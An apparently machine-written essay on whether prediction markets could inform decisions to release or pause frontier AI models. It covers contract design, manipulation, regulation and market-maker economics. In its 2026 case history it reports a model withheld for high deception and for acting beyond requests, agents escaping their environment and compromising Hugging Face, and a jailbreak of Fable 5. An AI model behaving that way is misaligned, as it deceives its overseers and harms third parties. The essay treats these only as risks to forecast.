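# Could prediction markets safely inform decisions to release or pause frontier AI models?

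## Prediction markets and the decisions they would inform

In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The price of a claim therefore tends to follow traders' opinion of how likely the event is. Economists have run and studied such markets since the late 1980s, mostly on elections. Public exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now list claims on sport, interest rates and the launch dates of AI models.

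Some people would like to use prediction market prices to help decide whether to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems of its time. AI companies and governments now face this decision several times a year. Their options also include releasing the model in stages, delaying it, withdrawing it or pausing its training.

### One trade, from purchase to payout

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a specified event happens. Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if, before 1 April, criminals use a particular AI model in a cyberattack that costs the victims more than $100 million. The contract trades at $0.30. A security analyst who puts the chance at 40% buys 100 contracts for $30. A second trader, who puts the chance at 20%, takes the other side and stakes $70. The exchange holds the $100.

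If the attack happens before 1 April, the analyst receives the $100, a profit of $70. If it doesn't, the second trader receives the $100, a profit of $30. Settlement is the exchange's ruling on whether the event happened and the payment that follows. The analyst can also sell before settlement. If alarming news pushes the price to $0.45 in February, the analyst can sell for $45, a profit of $15.

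At $0.30 the analyst expects to gain, because the contracts cost $30 and a 40% chance of $100 has an expected payout of $40. Anyone with an estimate above 30% has the same reason to buy, and anyone with a lower estimate has a reason to sell. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so people read $0.30 as an implied probability of 30%.

The market price depends on how much money backs each view, not on how many people hold it. In one standard model, each trader stakes the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth *w* and estimate *q* then buys *w*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) contracts at price *p*, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales cancel only when *p* equals the wealth-weighted average of the traders' estimates. If one trader has $9,000 and believes 20%, and another has $1,000 and believes 80%, the price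 settles at $0.26. This weighting helps if the richer trader is also better informed, but that is not guaranteed, and the only thing that favours it is the tendency of people who are often wrong to run out of money.

### When the price misstates the probability

Attitudes to risk can make a contract's price differ from the probability traders assign to the event. An insurer that would owe claims after a large cyberattack might pay $0.35 for a contract it thinks is worth $0.30, because the payout would arrive just when the insurer needed cash. Risk-averse traders also stake less than their confidence would justify, so a well-informed minority moves the price less than it could.

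Trading fees can keep the price a cent or two away from the best estimate indefinitely. If the fee is two cents a contract and the price is $0.30, a trader who thinks the probability is 31% has no reason to buy, and one who thinks it is 29% has no reason to sell.

Locking up traders' money for months does more damage, especially to contracts on unlikely events. Suppose a one-year contract on an event with a true chance of one in a thousand trades at $0.03. To correct the price, a trader has to sell, which means staking $0.97 now to receive $1 in a year, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays 5%, traders have no motive to push the price below about $0.048, and a reader would take an event with a 0.1% chance for one with a chance of nearly 5%. Some exchanges pay interest on the money they hold, which reduces the distortion. The problem still matters here because serious harm from any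 single release is probably unlikely, and a company deciding whether to launch would care a great deal about the difference between 0.1% and 4%.

### Kinds of market, and how to score them

Most large exchanges use an order book, a list of standing offers. One trader bids $0.29, another asks $0.31, and a trade occurs when somebody accepts an offer. In a rarely traded contract, the best bid may be $0.15 and the lowest asking price $0.45, which makes the market price close to guesswork. Liquidity is how much money people can trade before the price moves by a given amount, and such a contract has almost none. An automated market maker addresses this by replacing the order book with a program that always offers to trade. It sets the price by a formula, raising it after each purchase and lowering it after each sale. Whoever runs the market funds the program and may lose that money to better-informed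 traders, in effect paying them for a forecast.

In a play-money market, people trade points that they can't exchange for cash. They trade to win prizes, support charities or build a reputation for being right. Manifold is a well-known public example. Such markets are easier to open under gambling law, and a company can run one for its staff. The drawback is that careless traders lose nothing that matters to them.

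Judging any of these markets requires a record of many contracts. A market is well calibrated if its prices match how often events happen, so that about 30% of events priced at 30% occur. This is a modest standard, because a market can meet it without separating the events that will happen from those that won't. If three of ten events happen, a market that priced all ten at 30% is perfectly calibrated, but its prices did not help anyone identify those three in advance.

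The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards a forecaster for distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The market that priced everything at 30% scores 0.21. A second market that gave 80% to the three events that happened and 10% to the other seven scores 0.019, although its calibration is slightly off. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

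The Brier score is much less useful for comparing forecasts of rare events. If one release in a hundred leads to a serious incident, a market whose forecast is always 1% scores 0.0099 on average, and one whose forecast is always zero scores 0.0100. It would take a very long run of releases to learn which market to trust.

### How release decisions were made in 2026

On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. The company made this decision itself, based on evidence from its own use of the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg,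 in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Attackers could also use the model to find flaws, so Anthropic limited access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A wider release of models this capable would have to wait for safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

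On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

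The government knew very little, judging by Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), in which the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The evidence came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the exploit, though Anthropic is an interested party. The administration said publicly that it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

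The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, had examined the old and new safeguards. Jacobs noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that, under a new executive order, the government asks companies for access to models 30 days before public release.

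While Fable 5 was still offline, officials intervened in another launch, this time before it happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traced the request to OpenAI's conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. The concern was again that a capable model might help an attacker.

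On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back its own model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment in August and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Ray understood that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all, whereas the Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay.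 That difference could decide who gets paid on a prediction market contract about the model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

The last of these decisions concerned a model that did not yet exist. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he gave two main reasons: to improve the security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, roughly how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Some headlines reported it as a six-week pause in releases, but the pause in releases was separate. *Anthropic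 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its classifiers against misuse. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable.

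### Capability thresholds

AI companies' written safety policies set capability thresholds in advance. A company commits to particular safeguards before it releases a model that reaches a threshold or, at the higher levels, before it develops the model further. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, includes evaluations of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), and OpenAI released it. Crossing a threshold therefore need not stop a launch, but it raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet, and somebody still has to judge whether they meet it. Amodei would like a law with more force than these policies.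 ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes a proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

### What a forecast could add to test results

In the eighteen-day dispute between Anthropic and the government over Fable 5, the evidence that became public concerned what the model had done when prompted and what share of attempts a classifier stopped. Neither measures the chance that releasing the model leads to damage. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts lets one through if criminals try a hundred times, and 10,000 if they try a million times. The chance of damage also depends on how fast software makers fix flaws in their products and on whether an attacker could use another model instead, which was the central point of Anthropic's defence.

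The price of an event contract could combine all of this into a single estimate of the chance that real-world harm of a stated size occurs within, say, 90 days of release. People who follow ransomware gangs and experts on classifiers could both contribute to that estimate without understanding each other's field.

Financial markets already react to release decisions. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News. But that rise combines the effects of expected sales, regulation, reputation and whatever else moved investors that day, so nobody could extract the probability of a cyberattack from it.

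It is less clear how much a market would have helped in 2026. For the November delay, there was no finished model to test, so any evidence about its effects in the world would have been a forecast. In September, the decisive observations came from OpenAI's own work on an unreleased model, and outside traders could not have priced deception they had no way to know about. The June directive came three days after the launch, too soon for anyone to write a contract from scratch and attract traders to it. Even with a market in place, a 4% chance of a serious attack after release supports delay only if the chance without the release is lower. Estimating the chance without the release requires a second price, from what economists call a conditional market.

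### Monitoring, advisory and binding use

Suppose a good contract exists and trades actively. A company or an agency could still use its price in quite different ways.

The lightest use is monitoring, where people investigate when the price moves. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and such a team could also watch a price. If the contract on a serious attack went from $0.04 to $0.12 overnight, somebody would try to find out why. A false alarm would waste a few hours of work. It would be worse if staff became less vigilant because the price had not moved.

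When a prediction market is advisory, decision-makers weigh its price alongside their other evidence. A release committee might consider the price together with its test results, ask how much money was behind it, and disregard it if it came from only three traders. A bad price does harm by biasing the committee's judgement. A single number is easier to cite than a long safety report, particularly for an executive who already wants to launch.

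A binding rule would remove judgement from the decision. A company might publicly commit to delay any release if a contract's average price over the previous week exceeds $0.10. This would prevent a firm under commercial pressure from talking itself out of the delay at the last moment. But a manipulator, a trader who accepts a loss in order to move the price for its effect on others, would know exactly what price to reach and what reaching it would achieve. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival could compare the value of such a delay with the cost of keeping one contract's average price above $0.10 for a week, and the company's own shareholders might compare their losses from a delay with the cost of keeping the price down. Honest traders also face a problem. If a price of $0.11 stops the release, the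 attack they predicted probably never happens, and they lose their money because their warning was heeded, unless the exchange cancels their trades.

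## Writing and settling a contract on an AI incident or capability

A contract that pays $1 if criminals use a given AI model in a $100 million cyberattack before 1 April would be very hard to settle. Suppose a hospital chain loses $60 million to ransomware in March, and in May its insurer raises the estimated loss to $110 million. The attackers used several AI models, and nobody knows which mattered. Somebody has to decide whether the buyers get paid. If traders can't predict that decision, the price will partly reflect their guesses about it.

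An exchange has to fix at least six things before trading opens: the event, how severe it must be, what must have caused it, the deadline, the source of the facts, and who rules on disputes. This is easy for some AI contracts. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the terms of a contract on which organisation has the top-ranked language model, specifies that a public leaderboard called Arena is checked daily at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Kalshi ignores corrections to the leaderboard after the contract expires, and it can open a review of the outcome at its own discretion. A tie for first place doesn't pay. In Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, by contrast, the last tiebreaker is alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI if the two were still tied.

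### A contract on a serious incident

Incidents have no leaderboard. A first attempt at a contract on the danger of a new model might read:

> This contract pays $1 if Model M causes a serious cyberattack within 90 days of its release, according to credible reports.

The history of Claude Fable 5 shows how the terms "Model M" and "release" could cause disputes. If thieves had misused a partner's access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, traders would have argued over whether Mythos 5 counted as Model M. The 90 days could run from Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, ending on 7 September, or from its return on 1 July, ending on 29 September. After an attack in mid-September, the contract would have paid $1 if the 90 days were counted from the return, but nothing if they were counted from the launch.

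A contract on a "serious" incident needs a numerical threshold, such as a loss of $100 million, and a definition of which losses count. These could include the ransom, the cost of rebuilding systems, lost sales or the fall in the victim's share price.

"Causes" is the hardest word to replace. Attackers might use a model to find the flaw that let them in, or only to correct the grammar of a ransom note. Even in the first case, they might have found the flaw with another model, as Anthropic argued in the Fable 5 dispute. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the model, so the drafter has to rely on evidence an investigator could find, such as logs showing that the attackers used the model to write the code they used to break in. The price is then less useful for a release decision, because it also covers attacks that would have happened anyway.

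An attack may begin on day 80 but not be discovered until day 200, so the contract needs one deadline for the attack and a later one for the evidence.

Traders can disagree about what "credible reports" show even when millions of people watched the event, and the public can see much less of a cyberattack. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders bet about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" there. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, without a microphone. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis of the dispute by the law firm Steptoe, describes how Kalshi and Polymarket then had to rule on whether that was a performance.

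A second draft could read:

> This contract pays $1 if all four conditions hold: (1) an attacker gains unauthorised access to a computer system within 90 days of the moment Company C first lets the general public use Model M, counting days on which M is unavailable; (2) the victims' ransom payments, repair costs and lost revenue from the attack total at least $100 million; (3) the attacker used M, in any version and with any safeguards, to find or exploit a flaw on which the attack relied; and (4) within 12 months of the end of the 90 days, a court or a named government cybersecurity agency publishes findings that support conditions 1 to 3. Otherwise, it pays nothing. Three named reviewers, who may not trade the contract or work for Company C, rule on any dispute within 30 days and publish their reasons.

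If one group uses the same flaw against 500 firms, the text still doesn't make clear whether the firms' losses are added together. It also doesn't make clear whether it is enough for an agency to write that the attackers "probably" used M. Another clause or two would deal with both.

Even a well-drafted contract has drawbacks. Waiting 12 months for evidence locks up traders' money, which distorts the prices of contracts on unlikely events, and Company C may release several more models before it learns whether the forecast was any good. Precise wording also excludes some incidents that matter. The second draft would probably have paid nothing when OpenAI's own agents compromised Hugging Face, because no outside attacker had used the model. An exchange could list a separate contract for such accidents, but that would divide the available traders between the two contracts.

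### A contract on a capability

Capability milestones are easier to settle, because somebody can run a test. But "An AI model can hack into a company on its own before 1 July" is a poor contract, because traders might dispute whether it covers a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, or one that needs $50,000 of computing for each attempt. A better version would pay if a named testing body reports before 1 July that a model broke into a specified simulated network in at least five of ten attempts, without human help and for under $1,000 an attempt. The terms should specify the version of the test, so that nobody can make it easier after trading starts.

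Contracts should also state whether unreleased models count. Polymarket's *Next xAI model Arena debut* requires a model to be "launched and publicly accessible", which includes an open beta. This makes the contract easier to settle because anyone can check whether a model qualifies. But a company deciding whether to launch needs a forecast about a model that the public can't yet use, so traders have to trust whoever ran the test.

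Minor clauses can decide who gets paid. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* settles as No if the leaderboard permanently disappears. In that case, a similar Polymarket contract, described in Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026*, would use "another credible source". If Arena closed the day before a much stronger model came out, people who had bet on the score being reached would lose under the first contract but might still win under the second.

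### The AI contracts that people trade

The best-known AI contracts are on whose model will rank first on Arena at the end of the month. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) puts trading in Polymarket's version at $36.3 million for December 2025 and $4.2 million for October 2026. Kalshi's version drew $3.2 million in February 2026, its busiest month, and under $100,000 in October. The exchanges count volume differently, so these figures are better for tracking each exchange over time than for comparing the two.

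Polymarket traders bet on a company, while Kalshi traders bet on a named model. In October, Polymarket paid traders who had backed Google, but none of the three models on Kalshi's list came first, so everyone who had backed one of them lost. A trader who had correctly expected Google to lead could have made money on Polymarket and lost it on Kalshi.

Contracts on milestones attract much less money. Polymarket's contract on the highest Arena score of 2026 had drawn $89,000 from 378 traders by May, and its contract on the first company to reach 1,550 points had drawn $66,000. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) lists two contracts on Kalshi, with $77,000 bet on whether any model would reach certain scores before July and $832,000 on which companies would hold first place at any time in the year. Contracts on launches attract more, and The Information reported nearly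 $10 million in bets on one new OpenAI model. It also found that traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave even odds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as smart as a person, would arrive before 2036.

The questions closest to a release decision are on Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities without trading. On *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), 49 forecasters gave a 60% chance of a release without outside tests for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, forecasters on the site gave a 10% chance that the US government would have "formal veto power" over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. A judge resolving that question would have to decide whether the government's interventions in June 2026 amount to a formal veto.

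None of these contracts or questions concerns the harm that a released model does.

### What an Arena ranking measures

On Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns these votes, more than 5.3 million by April 2026, into ratings using Elo, a scoring system from chess. Voters tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. Arena offers a ranking with "style control", which corrects for this, but DeFi Rate notes that both exchanges settle contracts on the uncorrected ranking.

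These votes reveal little about danger. A person comparing two answers about holiday plans doesn't learn whether either model can hack a bank. Kalshi's contract paid out on Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, both in April, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and in June, the month of the Fable 5 shutdown. Anyone watching only these contracts would have missed both decisions. Safeguards may even lower a model's rank, since a voter who receives a refusal has good reason to pick the other answer.

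Asterisk (2026) found these markets too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. The author, who built Google's current internal prediction market, objected that Kalshi's weekly version covers only a few days and that Arena relies on votes instead of objective scores. The essay allows that better AI contracts could emerge, since many organisations would want the forecasts.

### Settling on a company's own report

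A contract could instead depend on what an AI company reports about its own model, for example whether OpenAI reports that a model has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. The company would then control much of the outcome, because it chooses when to test, how hard to test and when to publish, and it can rewrite the policy.

Kalshi and Polymarket have both listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has developed AGI. When The Information checked, traders put the chance for the following year at 11% to 15%. Because the contracts settle on the announcement, they would resolve to no if OpenAI built AGI without announcing it, and to yes if it announced a system that few outsiders would recognise as AGI.

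The effect on incident contracts is worse, because the price would depend on how likely the company is to disclose an incident. Suppose traders see a 5% chance of a serious incident inside a company, and a 40% chance that the company would disclose such an incident before the deadline. A contract that pays $1 if an incident is disclosed by then is worth $0.02. If the company then makes a believable promise to disclose every incident promptly, the value rises to $0.05, although its models are no more dangerous than before. A rule that delayed releases when the price reached $0.04 would therefore delay the company's launch because of its promise.

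It would help if a contract settled on a result published by an outside tester, such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Exchanges restrict who may trade. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* reproduces a Kalshi contract that bars employees of the organisation supplying the settlement data and anyone holding important non-public information. If an AI company supplied the data, this rule would bar its entire staff.

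### Rare, hidden and catastrophic events

Even a perfectly worded contract on a rare event gives people few chances to check whether its prices are calibrated. Suppose a market puts the chance of a serious incident at 4% for each of 20 releases, and none occurs. This would happen 44% of the time if the true chance were 4%, and 82% of the time if it were 1%, so the result is only weak evidence for one figure over the other. At 4% per release, the chance of seeing no incidents drops below 5% only after 74 releases. The calculation also assumes that releases are independent and equally risky, but models and defences change every few months.

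Exchanges could also list contracts on smaller incidents, with thresholds of $1 million and $10 million. These would settle as Yes more often and build a track record sooner. But traders who judge small frauds well may still misjudge an attack on a power grid.

Many incidents stay hidden. Attackers have no reason to publish their methods, and a firm that has paid a ransom may want to keep it from its customers. The best evidence that an attacker used a particular model is often in the developer's logs, but the developer has no logs if the attacker downloaded the model and ran it on private machines. Even when the facts come out, people may disagree about what they mean, as Anthropic and the US government did over the Amazon report. Since the contract pays only for incidents that investigators discover and attribute, its price will usually be lower than the chance of an incident.

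Winning a contract on a true catastrophe may be worthless. The buyer of a contract on an engineered pandemic, for example, gains only if the exchange still operates afterwards and the buyer is alive to spend the money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. Let *p* be the buyer's estimate of the chance of the catastrophe, and *s* the chance that the buyer can still use money if it happens. A dollar kept in cash is usable with probability 1 − *p* + *ps*, while the contract yields a usable dollar with probability *ps*. The most the buyer should pay is therefore *ps*/(1 − *p* + *ps*), which is zero if *s* is zero, however likely the catastrophe is. If *p* is 10% and *s* is 20%, the buyer should pay no more than about $0.022.

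Sellers likewise have reason to accept a low price, because they lose only in futures where money has little use. A price near zero on human extinction is therefore not evidence of safety. Contracts on warning signs avoid this problem if the financial system would survive the event. Examples include a model copying itself to outside servers, or a laboratory finding a model helping to design a pathogen.

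### When traders change the evidence

A contract needs a source that records events accurately, but traders may also interfere with that source. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. Polymarket originally took the closing price from a single reading of a feed that combines many exchanges. Someone who held the contract could therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds, push the price to or above its starting level, and collect the $1.

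The researchers compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before the contract's launch on 12 February 2026 and in the eight weeks after it. Once the contract was live, net buying or selling of Bitcoin in the final ten seconds of a window was about 50% higher relative to the rest of the window. The increase was largest when the outcome was still close to even. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

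The study classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. A side priced at 90% or more just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time in manipulated windows where the late trading went against it. The gains went to 821 of roughly 243,000 wallets, which made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The study identified these wallets by their profits and had no direct evidence of intent, so some of the owners may have been lucky.

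On 7 August Polymarket began settling on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push now moved the result only a sixth as far. Dai and colleagues applied the same method to the 79 days before the switch and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. The same wallets made $8,000 in the 79 days afterwards. Any group chosen for its past winnings tends to do worse later, so that comparison exaggerates the effect. However, the surge in late Bitcoin trading also largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed who won.

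Arena contracts have the same weakness because they settle on a single reading at an announced time. On 24 November Google's three best models had scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523, so a small shift could have changed which of them Kalshi paid out on. A trader who recognised a model's style could vote for it repeatedly, and a developer could enter a version tuned to please voters. Averaging a model's rank over a month would make a last-minute burst of votes less effective, but it wouldn't stop the tuning. On a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, the easiest manipulation would be to train a model on the answers. Averaging wouldn't prevent that either, so the testers would have to keep the questions secret.

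A public database of AI incidents might be even easier to manipulate. A trader holding a contract priced at $0.04 could submit an invented or exaggerated report the day before the deadline, and traders on the other side could press the editors to mark the cause as unconfirmed. An incident happens once, so there is no series of readings to average. The contract could instead settle only on entries that have stood for 60 days and that two organisations have confirmed from separate evidence, though this would not stop a trader from causing a real incident. Kalshi ignores later corrections, which works well enough for a leaderboard, but an incident contract with that rule could pay out on a hoax that the editors withdrew a week later.

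### What US exchanges may list

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts in the United States as derivatives. A registered exchange can list a new contract without prior approval by certifying that it complies with the law. Congress gave the CFTC power to ban contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) traces a long dispute over the word "involve". The CFTC once blocked Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, arguing that trading them was itself a form of gaming. In 2024 a federal court disagreed, holding that only the event underlying the contract matters.

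The CFTC adopted the court's view in a final rule on 4 December 2026. Under the rule, a contract involves one of the listed activities only if its settlement depends on something that happens in that activity (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026). The agency then decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. A review must begin within ten days of listing and may last up to 90 days (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

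The second draft of the cyberattack contract would almost certainly count as involving unlawful activity, because settlement requires someone to break into a computer. In June, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed guidance under which contracts on federal crimes would be "highly likely" to fail the public-interest test. The agency feared that such contracts could reward criminals and inspire imitators, and it wanted people to report information about specific crimes to the authorities in confidence. Another objection to a contract on a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen is that the planners could buy No to make an attack look unlikely.

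The proposal made an exception for general crime rates over long periods. An exchange might therefore be able to list a contract on total American losses to ransomware next year, but its price would provide little information about any single model. A contract on a test score falls outside the listed activities, but the exchange must still ensure the contract is "not readily susceptible to manipulation".

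An exchange could also list the cyberattack contract and wait to see whether the CFTC objects. By late June 2026, the agency's current leadership had not opened any reviews of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the exchange listed the contract on the day of the model's release and the CFTC used all the time the new rule allows, the CFTC's decision would come on day 100, ten days after the period for a qualifying attack ended.

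## Thin markets and the cost of moving a price

A legal and carefully worded contract on AI-enabled cyberattacks could still fail because hardly anyone trades it. Among 210,608 Kalshi contracts up to the end of 2025, the median had 47 trades (Le, 2026, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*). In a market that thin, one person can change the price with a small bet, and people who know better gain little by correcting it.

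### What a push costs

The cost of moving a price is easiest to calculate when an automated market maker takes the other side of every trade, because its formula determines the exact cost. Many markets on Manifold use a formula called the constant product rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) explain in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* before reporting their experiment with random price shocks.

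The program holds *y* Yes shares, which each pay one point if the event happens, and *n* No shares, which each pay one point if it doesn't. The price of a Yes share is *n*/(*n* + *y*), which rises as the program's supply of Yes shares falls. When a trader spends *x* points on Yes, the program creates *x* new shares of each kind. This adds no risk because one Yes share and one No share together always pay one point. The program then gives the trader enough Yes shares to bring the product of its Yes and No holdings back to *yn*.

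The program keeps all the new No shares, so the amount the trader spends equals the increase in *n*. At a price *p*, the ratio *n*/*y* equals *p*/(1 − *p*). Since the product *yn* stays constant, *n* must equal √(*yn*) × √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Raising the price from *p* to *p*′ therefore costs:

√(*yn*) × (√(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) − √(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

With 1,000 shares on each side, the price starts at 50% and √(*yn*) is 1,000. A trader who raises the price to 55% pays about 105.5 points and receives 201 Yes shares. The trader gains 95.5 points if the event happens and loses the 105.5 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 50% and the trader holds the shares to settlement, the expected loss is about 5 points. During Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, a dollar bought 100 Manifold points, so this trade would have tied up about a dollar and cost about five cents on average.

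A second trader who knows that the true chance is 50% can buy No shares until the price returns to 50%, and expects to gain the 5 points that the manipulator expects to lose. If it takes an hour of research to discover that 55% is wrong, few people will do it for 5 points. The incentive to act on real news is just as small. If the true chance has risen to 55%, the first person to find out can expect to earn about 5 points by raising the price. Multiplying both reserves by ten would make all these amounts ten times larger.

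### What a subsidy buys

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the best-known alternative. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one, and at settlement receives the new forecast's score and pays the old one's. A forecast's score is *b* times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, where *b* is a number the sponsor chooses. Someone who raises the probability from *p* to *p*′ gains *b* ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and loses *b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*′)) if it doesn't.

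Each trader takes over the payment owed to the previous one, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many people trade. In a yes/no market that opens at 50%, the most the sponsor can lose is *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move and increases the maximum loss in the same proportion.

A constant product market with 1,000 shares on each side can lose at most 1,000 points. A logarithmic market has the same limit if *b* is about 1,443. The table compares the two, assuming that the starting price is correct and the trader holds the shares to settlement.

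| Price move | Constant product: stake | Expected loss | Logarithmic: stake | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% to 55% | 105.5 | 5.0 | 152.0 | 7.3 |
| 4% to 10% | 129 | 48 | 93 | 37 |
| 10% to 4% | 1,899 | 74 | 1,322 | 48 |

The logarithmic rule resists manipulation better near 50%, and the constant product rule does better near 0% and 100%, where a contract on a rare disaster would usually trade. Chen and Pennock proved in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that, within a broad class of automated market makers with the same maximum loss, none can do better than another at every price. They also derived the minimum loss a sponsor must risk to provide a given level of liquidity. If a sponsor wants every one-cent move to require trading at least 1,000 shares, it has to accept a possible loss of at least $12,500.

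The last two rows matter for a rule that delays a release when the price reaches $0.10. A rival who wants to trigger the delay buys cheap Yes shares. A company that wants to hide a real 10% risk has to buy No shares at more than $0.90 each, so it needs about 14 times as much cash. Their expected losses differ much less, and the extra cash would matter little to a large company.

Suppose a government agency wants outsiders to investigate a new model's role in cyberattacks. An investigation costs $10,000, and the market price is $0.04. Under the logarithmic rule, an analyst who discovers that the true chance is 10% can expect to earn 0.0335*b* by moving the price to $0.10. That covers the cost of the investigation only if *b* is at least $298,000, and *b* would have to be larger if most investigations found that the price was about right.

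If the agency opened this market at 50%, it could lose up to $207,000. On average, about three-quarters of that would go to the first traders for moving the price to 4%, an estimate everybody already knew. Hanson advises opening the market at the sponsor's own estimate. If the agency opens it at 4% and that estimate is sound, its average loss is at most $50,000. But if the attack happens, the agency could lose as much as $960,000, and an attacker who bought Yes before striking could collect most of it.

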